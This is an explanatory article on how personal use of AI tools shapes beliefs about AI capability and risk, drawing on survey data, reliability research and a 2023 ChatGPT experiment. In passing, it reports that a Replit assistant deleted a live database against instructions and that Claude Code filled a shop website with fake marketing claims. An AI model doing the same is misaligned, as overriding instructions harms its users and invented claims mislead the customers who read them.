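# Hands-on experience with AI tools as evidence about capability and risk

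## From one session with an AI tool to a belief about AI

Hands-on experience with AI tools is what a person learns about artificial intelligence by using it rather than by reading or hearing about it. Many people rely on this experience to judge what AI systems can do and how dangerous they are. Their judgments differ widely, and surveys find a gap between people who use AI often and people who never do. Some of the disagreement comes from what people hoped or feared beforehand, and some arises because two people who both say they have "tried AI" may have tried very different things.

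### Two users in the same week

Ruth and Daniel, two fictional people, each use an AI tool in the same week of February 2026. What happens in their sessions happened to real users early that year.

Ruth uses voice mode in the free version of ChatGPT to ask a question that a friend sent her. She wants to wash her car, and the car wash is 50 metres away. Should she walk or drive? ChatGPT tells her to walk because it is so close, overlooking that the car has to be there too. Ruth plays the recording to her family and concludes that AI talks well but understands nothing, that progress has stalled, and that warnings about its dangers are advertising.

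Daniel pays for a subscription to Claude Code, a programming tool made by Anthropic. He asks it to think up and build an online business that will earn him $1,000 a month and require no work from him beyond running one program. The tool asks him three multiple-choice questions and then works alone for an hour and fourteen minutes. It produces a single file that puts a working shop online, selling sets of 500 ready-made AI prompts for $39. Daniel concludes that AI can now do a professional's job, that it is improving faster than most people realise, and that this ought to frighten everyone.

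According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), a Mastodon user named Kevin posted Ruth's question after putting it to four chatbots, all of which answered "walk", and a later discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News drew 943 comments. Daniel's session is one that Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor, described in One Useful Thing's *Claude Code and What Comes Next* in January 2026. Mollick drew a more careful conclusion than Daniel does. He noticed that the tool had filled the site with fake marketing claims, and he removed the sales link, which would have collected real money.

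Ruth and Daniel both describe accurately what they saw. In April 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described two groups that closely resemble them, as reported in The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*. One group had tried free ChatGPT or its voice mode, and the other used the newest systems for professional programming, mathematics and research. He thought the two groups were talking past each other. This was his impression, and he gave no data for it, but the differences between the tools are documented.

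### Models, products, tiers and agents

A model is the trained system that produces the answers. A product is the website, phone app or program through which a person uses a model, and one product can contain several models. Ruth used ChatGPT's voice mode, which the programmer Simon Willison pointed out in April 2026 ran on a much older and weaker model than the rest of the product, with a stated knowledge cutoff of April 2024. People tend to assume that the AI they can talk to is the smartest one, Willison (2026) wrote. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, replaced that voice model in July. The new one passes harder questions to a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models available at a given date, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). So Ruth's verdict was about a model that was already old when she tried it and that ChatGPT no longer offers by default.

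A tier is a user's level of access, such as free, paid or the most expensive plan, and it determines which models, settings and usage limits the user gets. People on different tiers can all correctly say they use ChatGPT while using different models. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), from October 2026 people on the free plan and the low-cost Go plan chatted with GPT-6 Luna, while Plus, Pro and Business subscribers chatted with GPT-6 Sol. The Pro reasoning setting used a third model, GPT-6 Astra, and a $500-a-month plan added a faster version of Astra for long work tasks and coding.

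Daniel instead had an agent, which is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. Mollick calls the software that supplies those tools a harness, and in One Useful Thing's *A Guide to Which AI to Use* he argues that the same model behaves very differently in different harnesses. He gives Claude Code as an example. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and a long job can reach that limit. In an ordinary chat, the oldest part of the conversation then drops out, which rarely matters. Claude Code instead summarizes the work so far, clears the space and continues from the summary. It can also open a browser and scroll through the site it has just built to look for faults. People who have only used AI in a chat window haven't seen it work this way.

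### The steps from use to belief

Between a session and an opinion about AI there are several steps, and Ruth and Daniel part ways at nearly all of them.

The first factor is the version of the tool. Platformer's *Claude Code for writers*, a journalist's account, isolates its effect fairly well because the same person kept making the same kind of request. For about three years, the journalist asked each major new model to build a basic piece of software and got something useless. Then, using Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5, the journalist spent about an hour typing in English and got a personal website far better than any they had managed before. Until that week, the journalist's experience had supported the belief that AI couldn't build software for someone like them.

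The tasks Ruth and Daniel chose matter at least as much as the versions they used. In February 2026, Felix Wunderlich of Opper, a company that gives developers access to many models, put the car-wash question to 53 of them. *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* reports that Claude Opus 4.5, the model that built Mollick's shop, got it wrong ten times out of ten. Wunderlich ran every model on default settings and without tools, so more thinking time might have helped. If Daniel had asked Ruth's question, he might well have got the same answer she did, from a system that could also put a business online while he had lunch.

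Neither Ruth nor Daniel picked a task at random. Ruth's question spread, and so reached her, because chatbots fail it. Daniel chose programming, where recent gains had been among the largest. Researchers who collect trick questions are open about this kind of selection. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) built 1,145 questions on the same pattern as Ruth's, each with a hidden impossibility and some distracting numbers, and kept the ones that made a strong model fail. The best of the 12 models they tested, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap 54.8% of the time. They warn that the set exposes weaknesses and does not estimate how often such failures occur in everyday use. Questions in viral posts are selected in the same way, but readers see them without that warning.

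The user's belief then depends on what they notice and remember. The availability heuristic is judging how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman (1973) proposed the idea in *Availability*. They noted that ease of recall is a reasonable guide because it generally tracks real frequency, but that other factors also affect it and lead to systematic errors. If Ruth had also asked the voice assistant for a recipe, a bus route and the plot of a film, and had got three decent answers, she would probably not be telling anyone about them. Daniel remembers the shop going live more easily than the invented claims on its pages.

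Then the user generalises. Ruth goes from one riddle to "understands nothing", and Daniel goes from one website to "a professional's job". This kind of leap is much less safe with AI than with people, because AI ability is jagged, meaning that it does not follow what people find easy or hard. An adult who did not see that the car has to be at the car wash would probably not make a good programmer, but the same inference is unreliable for an AI. Reactions to the car-wash question on social media show how quickly people make it anyway. IBM's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge doesn't mean what you think* describes two main camps: sceptics who took the answer as proof that AI is not intelligent, and defenders who blamed the question for being unclear. The defenders' complaint looks weak, because when Wunderlich arranged for 10,000 people to answer the same question, 71.5% chose to drive. However,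 more than a quarter of them gave the answer that Ruth took as proof that AI has no intelligence.

A conclusion about progress, unlike one about capability, needs evidence from at least two points in time. Ruth has one, and Daniel may have two if he remembers how an earlier tool handled a similar job. Impressions also go out of date quickly because AI is improving fast. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tracks a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. If the time horizon doubled every four months, for example, it would grow roughly fivefold between Ruth's session in February and the start of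 December. The measure covers mostly software tasks, so it is weak evidence of how a voice assistant handles riddles, but an opinion about AI coding from February 2026 describes a tool that professionals no longer use.

The last step is the conclusion about risk. Ruth and Daniel both infer how dangerous AI is directly from how capable they think it is. Ruth thinks AI is weak and therefore harmless, while Daniel thinks it is strong and therefore dangerous.

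### Capability, reliability and risk belief

That shortcut fails because three different things are in play, and any one of them can change while the others stay put.

Capability is what a system can do under given conditions, including the version, the settings and the tools supplied. Wu and colleagues took cases where models had spotted the trap but gone along with the request anyway, and asked them about the underlying fact without the distracting task. The models could often supply the right common sense. Adding a short instruction also removed much of the problem, without retraining. So when someone concludes that a model "can't do this", that may be true only for the way they phrased the question, and the same model may succeed a minute later with different wording.

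Reliability is how often a system succeeds at a task it is capable of doing, so one attempt cannot show it. When Wunderlich asked each of the 53 models once, 11 gave the right answer. Over ten attempts each, only five models were right every time. OpenAI's GPT-5 was right seven times in ten, so a person who tried it once would probably have called it sensible but might well have called it stupid. Sonar passed the single try and then failed all ten repeats, while GLM-4.7 failed the single try and got six of the ten repeats right.

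The same thing happens on harder work. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, meaning that it was expected to succeed about half the time on tasks that take a human expert that long. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. Its results varied from one run to the next only on the remainder. A user whose regular work fell in the first group would think the tool dependable, while a colleague with slightly different work would find it useless, however many times they tried.

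*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses "reliability" more broadly, to cover whether a system gives the same result on repeated runs, whether it copes with small changes in wording or surroundings, whether its stated confidence matches its success rate, and how bad its failures are. The paper measures consistency on a single task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. A system that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, because a user knows what to expect from it. GPT-5, which got the car-wash question right in seven of ten runs, scores 0.16. In the paper's tests of 15 models, large gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability. The models date from early 2026 or before, so the size of that gap may have changed, but accuracy and reliability are still distinct properties.

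A risk belief is a person's view of how likely AI is to harm them or society, and how severely. People can come to see more risk in AI as their opinion of the technology falls. Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people, in which the most common worry about AI was that it is unreliable. They also mention an assistant made by the company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. Ruth could keep her low opinion of AI and still have good reason to worry about where companies use it.

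The severity of failures can also be hard to judge from brief use. Rabanser and colleagues calculate operational risk as the probability that a system breaks a rule multiplied by the average severity when it does, and subtract the result from 1 to get a safety score. An agent that makes a minor slip, with severity 0.25, in 4% of its tasks scores 0.99. So does an agent that behaves perfectly in 99% of tasks and does the worst possible thing, with severity 1, in the other 1%. This is one reason the researchers keep safety out of their overall average. For a week or two, the second agent would probably feel like the better one to use, because it breaks rules less often.

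### What first-hand use offers

Personal experience still has value as evidence. Users see the whole output, including the dull parts that a demonstration or news story leaves out, and no seller or journalist chooses what they see. They can also try AI on work they know well, where they are often better judges of quality than any general test. An accountant, for example, can tell whether a tax explanation is right. In his guide, Mollick similarly advises people to use AI on something that actually needs doing and to push back when the answer is poor.

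These advantages shrink when the user takes the task from someone else, as Ruth did, or cannot check the result. While writing his account of Claude Code, Mollick had the tool build him a game about the rise and fall of civilisations, and it went smoothly throughout. He could see that the game ran, but he said he was sure it was full of problems that a competent programmer would catch and he could not.

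Other limits apply even to careful users who bring their own tasks. They try a few versions of a tool, at particular dates, on a small and unrepresentative set of tasks. They seldom repeat a task to check whether the result holds, or do it both with and without AI to measure the time saved. They may never encounter rare failures, and they usually don't see harms to other people.

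## What frequent users, occasional users and non-users believe

Pollsters have asked tens of thousands of people how often they use AI and how they feel about it. In surveys from late 2025 and 2026, people who use AI often are much more excited about it than people who never use it, and far more willing to trust its answers. They are also somewhat less worried, although most frequent users in the United States still worry. Pollsters have hardly measured what people think AI can do.

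### How far apart users and non-users are

One of the widest gaps appears in a survey the polling company Ipsos conducted for Google. Google's *From experimental to essential* (2026) reports that 86% of people who use AI "a lot" are more excited about its possibilities than concerned about its risks, compared with 69% of users in general and 29% of non-users. Ipsos (2026) interviewed about 1,000 adults online in each of 21 countries between 22 September and 10 October 2025.

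The 69% figure covers all users, including those who use AI a lot, so the figure for occasional users must be lower. For instance, if a third of users used AI a lot, the figure for the other two-thirds would be about 60%, roughly midway between frequent users and non-users.

The wording of the question probably widened the gap. The excited and the concerned add up to 100% in each of the three groups, with nobody in the middle, so a person who is barely more excited than concerned counts the same as a person with no concerns. In 2025 Pew Research Center, a non-partisan US polling organisation, surveyed people in 25 countries and let them answer that they were equally concerned and excited. *How People Around the World View AI* reports that a median of 42% chose that answer, 34% were more concerned, and 16% were more excited. In Google's survey 53% were more excited. The countries and samples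 differ, but a difference that large suggests that many people lean only slightly one way.

Gallup tested questions for a worldwide survey with Microsoft in interviews with 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Lau and Nugroho's *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* reports that many would not choose when asked whether AI made them feel more hopeful or more worried about the future. One woman in India said she was 70% hopeful and 30% worried. Gallup's final questionnaire therefore asks a separate yes-or-no question about each emotion.

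Gallup then interviewed about 1,000 people in each of 37 countries between April and July 2026, according to Begeek's *IA : aux États-Unis, même les usagers quotidiens restent inquiets* (2026). Writing for Gallup, Diego-Rosell (2026) reports in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* that optimism outweighs concern across those countries, while Western countries report high levels of worry. Antipov (2026) gives the figures by frequency of use in *Опрос Gallup показал разрыв между массовым использованием ИИ и страхом*. In the United States, 68% of daily users said AI worried them, compared with 80% of less frequent users and 74% of people who had never used it. In Canada, the figures were 54%, 72% and 69%.

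Daily users worry the least in both countries. Occasional users, if anything, worry slightly more than people who never use AI, though that difference could be chance. Each national sample has only about 1,000 people, and fewer than 300 of those in Canada are daily users, so the figure for that group has a margin of error of about six points either way. The 18-point gap between Canada's daily and occasional users is well outside that margin, but the three-point gap between occasional users and never-users is within it. There is no sign in either country that people who use AI occasionally worry less than those who never use it.

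"Daily" also covers a wide range of people. Lau and Nugroho report that in Gallup's test interviews, people who used AI once a day felt very differently from those who used it many times a day, so the final question separates the two groups. Morning Consult surveyed 1,501 US adults online between 27 and 30 May 2026 for the Washington AI Network, a forum for government, industry and researchers. The network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) compares the 18% who use AI several times a day with the public as a whole.

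The heavy users differed from the public by 20 to 40 percentage points on nearly every question. On regulating AI, 44% of them would trust the judgement of an AI company's chief executive over that of their member of Congress, compared with 26% of the public. 43% would be more likely to support a candidate who had used AI to write speeches or advertisements, compared with 17% of the public. Two-thirds of them supported having an AI data centre nearby, compared with 34% of the public.

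That sample includes only about 270 heavy users, so each of their figures could be off by around six points. The network released the results on the day of its awards gala, whose sponsors included Anthropic, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies that make or sell AI, and it offers the detailed tables only to journalists who ask. In the week before the survey, 58% of heavy users had acted on an AI's advice without checking it elsewhere, compared with about a quarter of the public. Part of that gap exists because a third of Americans have never used a chatbot and so could not have done this. Among people who have used one, the share works out at nearly 40%, which narrows the gap from 33 points to about 20.

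Google, Microsoft and the gala's sponsors all benefit if the public believes that people view AI more favorably once they try it. That is a reason to read their summaries carefully, but it does not explain away the gap, since Gallup's figures include the unflattering finding that two-thirds of daily US users are worried.

None of these surveys can show why the gap exists. Pablo Diego-Rosell of Gallup told 404 Media that causality was the biggest unanswered question (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). Experience might make people more comfortable with AI, or people who already trust it might be more willing to use it. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), which reports Pew's survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, gives some support to the second possibility. Six in ten people who don't use chatbots named lack of interest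 as a major reason, and concerns about privacy and accuracy came next, so some of them had a low opinion of AI before they had any experience of it.

### Trust, excitement and two kinds of risk

Poll reports often use "attitudes to AI" to cover at least five things: whether people trust AI's answers, whether the technology excites them, what they believe it can do, what they expect it to do to their own lives, and what they expect it to do to society. Users and non-users differ a lot on some of these and only a little on others.

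Gallup's American figures give the best evidence that use of AI is more strongly associated with trust than with worry, because the same people answered questions about both. Antipov reports that 45% of daily users trust AI completely or to a large extent to give accurate information, compared with 26% of weekly users, 15% of people who use it less often and 8% of those who have never used it. The share who worry about AI is only six points lower among daily users than among those who have never used it. Trust and worry are compatible, since a bookkeeper who finds that a chatbot is usually right about tax forms may worry about her job for that reason.

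Frequent users may also trust AI more without being more careless. In the Morning Consult survey, 34% of daily users said they always check AI's answers against another source, compared with 15% of the public. Excluding people who have never used a chatbot would again narrow the difference, to roughly 34% against 22%. The group that most often acts on unchecked answers therefore also has the largest share of people who say they always check. Frequent users ask AI far more questions, which gives them more chances both to check answers and to act on unchecked ones.

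Gallup's question covers only trust in AI's accuracy. Diego-Rosell pointed out to Gault that people might also ask whether AI is safe, fair, transparent or protective of their privacy. Even on accuracy, the median share of people with high trust across the 37 countries was only 36%, and the share exceeded half only in Israel, Vietnam, China and Nigeria.

People are often both excited about AI and afraid of it. Ipsos (2026), in its separate AI Monitor survey of 32 countries, found that people under 35 were the age group most likely to be excited about AI (56%) and most likely to be nervous about it (52%). Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, from a study of 47 countries, reports that 68% of people were optimistic and 61% worried, so at least 29% must have been both. One South African in Gallup's test interviews proudly called ChatGPT the fifteenth employee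 of his company, but he was uneasy about what it would do to jobs in his country and also said, "This thing is gonna kill us". In Google's survey, he would have had to choose between excited and concerned.

People also expect AI to be better for themselves than for society. In Pew's February survey, 40% of US adults thought AI would have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years and 16% a positive one, while 31% expected a negative effect on their own lives and 23% a positive one. Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, reports a similar pattern in Gallup's survey. A majority of people who had heard of AI expected it to improve their daily lives in 25 of the 37 countries, but a majority expected it to be good for their country in only 18. A British participant in the test interviews was not so worried personally, but was worried about jobs, especially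 for people early in their careers.

A person who uses AI every day has first-hand evidence about whether it helps them, but very little about what it does to employment, elections or other people's privacy. This suggests that users and non-users would differ more about AI's personal effects than about its social ones. Pew could have tested this with its survey, but its tables on AI's impact divide people by age, gender, race, income, party and how much they have heard about AI, not by whether they use chatbots.

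### Beliefs about what AI can do

Ruth and Daniel disagree most about how capable AI is, and the polls that compare users with non-users barely cover this. Google reports on excitement; Gallup on awareness, use, emotions, expected impact and trust; and Morning Consult on trust, behaviour and politics. None of their published results show whether frequent users or non-users think AI can write a working program, diagnose an illness or run a business for a month.

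Some survey questions come close to the subject. Gallup's question about trust covers only how reliably AI gives information. Gottfried and colleagues found that about two-thirds of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly, but that is an opinion about whether the speed is desirable. People could hold it whether they think AI is improving slowly or very fast. Gottfried and colleagues also found that three in ten adults say chatbots help their productivity, but that depends on what people use chatbots for as well as what chatbots can do.

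Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes a rare numerical estimate. The American public expected generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images and other content, to assist 10% of US work hours by 2030, while experts expected 80%. This is a forecast of how widely people will use AI, so it depends on cost, regulation and habit as well as capability. But it can be checked against what happens, and it would be useful to know whether daily users said 10% or closer to 80%.

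Without such questions, an answer about worry is hard to interpret. Ruth is calm because she thinks AI is weak, but a daily user who finds it powerful and helpful might be just as calm. Worried people can differ in the same way, so a change in the share of people who are worried does not show whether the public's estimate of AI's capability has changed.

These published comparisons between users and non-users also don't cover the most severe risks, that AI could escape human control or threaten humanity as a whole. The South African businessman is a keen user who holds that fear, but one interview can't show how common it is among users. A headline that frequent users are less worried about AI could refer to worry about jobs, cheating, privacy or extinction, and the 68% and the 74% in Gallup's American figures may not even be worried about the same things.

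### Where heavy use and worry go together

Several of the countries, years and age groups with the most AI use do not have the lowest levels of worry about AI, so more use does not always go with less worry.

Chatbot use has grown quickly in the United States, but enthusiasm remains low. Google reports that the share of Americans using a chatbot rose from 29% to 40% in a year, and that only 33% were more excited than concerned at the end of that year. Some attitudes have become more negative. GZERO Media's *Welcome to the new digital divide* cites a Gallup survey in which excitement about AI among Americans aged 14 to 29 fell by 14 points over the past year to 22%, and anger rose by nine points to 31%. Pew found that the share of adults with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI rose from 62% in 2024 to 67% in 2026.

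Lower chatbot use explains part of American pessimism about AI, roughly eight points of the 20-point gap in excitement between the United States and the world. In Google's survey, 62% of people worldwide used a chatbot, and 69% of users and 29% of non-users were excited. Those figures imply that about 54% of people overall were excited, close to the 53% that Google reports. In the United States, only 40% used chatbots. If American users and non-users had been as excited as their counterparts worldwide, the US figure would have been 45%, but it was 33%. The remaining 12 points must come from American users, American non-users or both being less excited than similar people elsewhere.

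Rising use can also change who the users are. The first people to adopt a technology tend to be the most enthusiastic, and later users include people whose employer or school expects them to use it. Average enthusiasm among users can then fall even if no individual changes their mind.

Age is also an exception to the pattern. Gottfried and colleagues found that 66% of Americans under 30 use chatbots, compared with 23% of those aged 65 and over. Yet the under-30s were more likely to expect AI to harm society (48% versus 35%) and to harm them personally (37% versus 28%), while the older group was much more likely to be unsure. Upper-income Americans use chatbots at the same rate as the under-30s, but 34% of them expected a positive effect on their own lives and 24% a negative one. Among the under-30s, only 20% expected a positive effect and 37% a negative one. Young people who use chatbots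 may still be more hopeful than young people who don't, but if so, something else about being young in 2026 makes both groups less hopeful. The loss of entry-level office work is an obvious candidate, and GZERO Media names it as a source of North American opposition.

The clearest reversal is between countries. In Gallup's survey, the seven rich Western countries have more daily users than the rest of the sample and also the highest levels of worry, which Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West". The table shows this alongside the figures for individuals, which all come from Antipov.

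| Comparison | More use | Less use |
|---|---|---|
| People in the United States | Daily users: 68% worried | Less frequent users: 80% worried; never-users: 74% |
| People in Canada | Daily users: 54% worried | Less frequent users: 72% worried; never-users: 69% |
| Countries | Seven rich Western countries, where 29% use AI daily on average: 57% to 74% worried | The other 30 countries, where 17% use AI daily on average: no more than 57% worried |

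Within the United States and Canada, the people who use AI most are the least worried, yet worry is more common in whichever of the two groups of countries uses AI more. Both patterns hold because worry varies much more between countries than between users and non-users within a country. Daily users are the least worried Americans, but 68% of them are worried, a higher share than in the population of any other country surveyed. The Netherlands is next at 67%. If every American became a daily user and worried as often as daily users do now, the national figure would fall from 74% to 68% and would still be the highest in the survey.

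The last row of the table, taken alone, does not show that using AI frightens people. Drawing that conclusion would be an example of the ecological fallacy, which is the use of group averages to draw conclusions about individuals in those groups. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and infer from the first two rows alone that worry will fade in any country where use spreads. The American figures do not support that.

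Countries with high AI use are not necessarily worried about it, either. Begeek reports that Singapore has the largest share of daily users in the survey, at 46%, and that 77% of people there who know about AI think it will help the country. In China, 35% use AI every day and 90% report positive feelings about it. The worry seems to come from something the seven Western countries share. "Western" may be too broad a label, since five of the seven are the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Ireland and New Zealand, and the results so far leave out France, Germany and Australia. However, a separate Pew survey of 37 countries found a similar pattern, with concern about AI especially widespread in high-income countries (Lippert, 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*).

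Pew's 2025 survey shows a similar reversal for internet use. People who go online less often were more likely to be more concerned than excited about AI. But concern was among the highest in the United States, Italy and Australia, where most people are online and about half of adults were more concerned than excited.

Why people in rich Western countries worry more about AI is an open question. GZERO Media suggests that North America has many office workers whose jobs AI could affect, and that Americans see more news about AI because many of the companies building it are there. Negative feelings about AI outnumber positive ones in three places, the United States, Egypt and Palestine. Discussing these places, Diego-Rosell suggested to Gault that people who already live with a lot of stress or worry bring it to their judgement of AI. These explanations could all be partly right, and none of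 them depends on a person's experience of using a chatbot.

### Using AI and knowing about it

Hearing a lot about AI is different from using it a lot, though the two tend to go together. Pew's tables give a rough idea of how views vary with how much people have heard. Among Americans who had heard or read a lot about AI, 29% expected it to have a positive effect on their own lives, compared with 17% of those who had heard a little. The share expecting a negative effect was 31% in both groups, while the share who were unsure was 12% among those who had heard a lot and 24% among those who had heard a little. The pattern was similar for society, with 39% of those who had heard a lot and 41% of those who had heard a little expecting harm. People who have heard more about AI are therefore more hopeful and less unsure, but about as likely to expect harm. This counts a little against the idea that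 news coverage explains American worry, although people who follow AI news are probably also more likely to use AI.

Knowing about AI and using it can be linked to different views of it. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study by Lee and colleagues of how the public sees ChatGPT. People who knew more about ChatGPT saw greater risks in it, while people who had used it tended to recognise its benefits.

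Li and colleagues studied which kinds of AI failure people know about. They recruited 960 people in the United States through an online research platform and randomly assigned each one a story about a fictional chatbot called Waso. The 24 stories drew on real incidents and a list of 12 ways generative AI goes wrong. In one, Waso invents a local law that lets the user move a fence by two feet. In another, it suggests a recipe containing nuts for a friend with a nut allergy. In others, the problem comes from the data the developers collected. When the user asks for places to visit, Waso gives an address with a real person's name, email address and phone number. When the user asks about current events, it copies long passages from a newspaper that charges for access.

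Participants were widely aware of failures that show in the output, such as made-up facts, but often unaware of failures that start with a developer's choices, such as how a company gathers its data. The researchers conclude that a person can be good at using AI and still not know about harms that arise in building it. A user can catch a chatbot inventing a law, but a correct answer looks the same whether or not the company had permission to use the text behind it. Participants were recruited from a research platform and were probably more comfortable with technology than most people, so the wider public may know even less about these problems.

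In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025), Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel found that people who understood AI less well were usually more willing to use it, the opposite of what most people would guess. They drew on data from several countries and six further studies.

People who understood AI less tended to see it as less capable and less ethical, and they feared it more. Yet they were keener to use it, because it seemed magical to them and they felt awe when it did things that appear to need human qualities, such as writing a poem. The link between lower understanding and keenness weakened for tasks that people don't think of as especially human. These findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that people try AI, come to understand it and therefore like it. Someone may use it often because it astonishes them, while knowing very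 little about how it works or where it fails.

Frequent use does not necessarily make AI seem more like a machine, either. In *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models* (2024), Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 people in the United States how capable ChatGPT was of having experiences. About two-thirds gave it at least some possibility of consciousness, and more frequent users gave higher ratings. The study is now mainly of historical interest, since ChatGPT was far weaker then and many more people use chatbots now. It was also a single survey, so it can't show that frequent use raised the ratings. People already inclined to see a mind in ChatGPT may have used it more because they enjoyed talking to it more.

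## Whether using AI changes people's beliefs about it

In Google's survey, 86% of people who use AI a lot were more excited than concerned about it, compared with 29% of non-users. This gap could have arisen in three ways. Using AI may change what people believe about it. People who already like AI may be more likely to start using it. Or another factor, such as occupation, may make people both more likely to use AI and more likely to think well of it.

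Because polls can't separate these explanations, some researchers have randomly assigned people to use AI or not, and others have tracked opinion over months or years. In one experiment, using the 2023 version of ChatGPT for about half an hour made people moderately more favourable to AI. In studies of longer use, some people's trust rose while other people's fell.

### A gap that needs no change of mind

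In a hypothetical town of 100 people, 50 are optimistic about AI and 50 are pessimistic. When a chatbot becomes available, 80% of the optimists and 20% of the pessimists start using it. The users are then 40 optimists and 10 pessimists, and the non-users are 10 optimists and 40 pessimists, so 80% of users are optimistic, compared with 20% of non-users. This 60-point gap is slightly wider than Google's, even though using the chatbot has changed nobody's mind. It is a selection effect, a difference between users and non-users that existed before use and influenced who became a user.

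The pollster could even get the direction of the influence wrong. Suppose a quarter of the optimists who try the chatbot are disappointed and become pessimists. Then 30 of the 50 users are optimistic, or 60%, which is still three times the share among non-users. The pollster might conclude that using the chatbot makes people more optimistic, even though its only effect was to make some users pessimistic.

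Occupation, education and gender can also produce a gap between users and non-users. University of Exeter's *Research shows social divides in how Germans use and perceive Generative AI* reports that 14% of professionals and managers in Germany see generative AI as a threat to their jobs, compared with 27% of people in administrative, sales or service work and 30% of manual workers. Graduates worry less than people without a degree (16% against 31%), and men less than women (20% against 34%). If graduates in professional jobs also have the most reason to use AI at work, users will be less worried than non-users even if using it doesn't change anyone's beliefs.

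Occupation probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because only 13% of the Germans who use generative AI see it as a threat. If it did, the figure for users would fall between the 14% for professionals and managers and the 30% for manual workers, and it would be as low as 14% only if every user were a professional or a manager. But selection could still explain the rest, since a clerk who fears AI may avoid it.

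An experiment avoids these problems by randomly assigning people to use AI or not. The two groups then have roughly the same mix of optimists and pessimists, and of occupations. If the groups' beliefs later differ by more than chance would produce, using AI is the likely cause.

### Half an hour of office work with ChatGPT

In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) studied whether using AI changes people's beliefs about it. Between 19 and 28 July 2023, they gave 1,041 working-age adults in the United Kingdom three writing and reading tasks. They encouraged 504 of the participants to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to use it.

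The participants first improved a harshly worded email, full of spelling mistakes, about a workplace dispute. They then read two texts of about 500 words, one for and one against a universal basic income, and judged how persuasive each was. They also answered three questions about a difficult passage adapted from a law school admission test. The survey took a median of 28 minutes. The researchers paid participants double the usual rate and offered a bonus to the best-performing tenth of each group, so they had a reason to try.

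Everyone then answered the same questions about AI, their jobs and government policy. The table gives the share of each group that agreed with each statement or thought it likely.

| Statement | Without ChatGPT | With ChatGPT | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People like me are likely to benefit from AI | 61.7% | 70.5% | +8.8 |
| AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks | 48.9% | 56.4% | +7.5 |
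| The government should limit some forms of AI | 66.6% | 58.3% | −8.3 |
| AI poses a serious threat to humanity | 48.8% | 38.6% | −10.2 |
| AI, software or a robot will replace my job within five years | 19.1% | 16.4% | −2.7 |
| I will lose my job within five years because I, or my skills, fall behind on technology | 9.2% | 9.4% | +0.2 |

The differences on the first four statements are unlikely to be due to chance, but each has a margin of error of about six points either way. The true effect on the "threat to humanity" answer, for example, could be anywhere from 4 to 16 points. In their text, the researchers summarise the gains as 5 to 8 points and the falls as 7 to 10. The two differences on job loss could easily be due to chance.

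These results went against the researchers' prediction, registered before they collected the data, that using ChatGPT would make people more afraid for their jobs and more negative about AI. This makes it less likely that they read the answer they hoped for into the data.

Job fears did not change on average, but they moved in opposite directions in different groups. Without ChatGPT, 13% of women and 8% of men thought they would lose their job for lack of technological skill. With it, 7% of women and 10% of men did. The same fear rose from 6% to 14% among people without a degree and fell from 11% to 8% among graduates, though the fall is small enough to be chance. The difference by education is plausible, but all these results need replicating before anyone relies on them, because Haslberger and colleagues compared several subgroups on several questions, and a few differences of this kind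 will turn up by chance.

Although the ChatGPT group liked AI more, they also gave more support to state-funded training for workers affected by it. The difference was about a fifth of a point on a five-point scale. They also placed themselves slightly further to the left politically. The researchers think people expected AI to be good for them but disruptive for others, and wanted help for the others. In polls, people are similarly more hopeful about AI's effect on their own lives than on society.

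At the end, participants wrote about what matters most in dealing with AI's effects on work. Both groups' answers were equally positive in tone. The ChatGPT group wrote slightly more about AI's technical limitations and slightly less about job losses and the need for retraining or income support. (The analysis excluded 38 answers that ChatGPT had probably written, all but one from the ChatGPT group.) These differences were under two percentage points, but they could mean that some people became less worried because AI impressed them less than they had expected, as when Ruth infers from a silly answer that AI is harmless. However, most of the people who used ChatGPT rated it useful or very useful, so disappointment can't be the main explanation.

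Haslberger and colleagues picked tasks that would show off what generative AI could do, such as tidying up an angry email, which ChatGPT already did well in 2023. A half-hour of riddles like the car-wash question might have moved opinion the other way. The experiment therefore measures the effect of a fairly good first half-hour with AI, which could differ from the effect of using AI in general.

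The participants also answered within minutes of finishing, and nobody asked them again a week later. The ten-point fall in the share who see AI as a threat to humanity is particularly hard to interpret, because correcting an email gives people almost no evidence about that. A pleasant experience may have made them feel better about AI in general.

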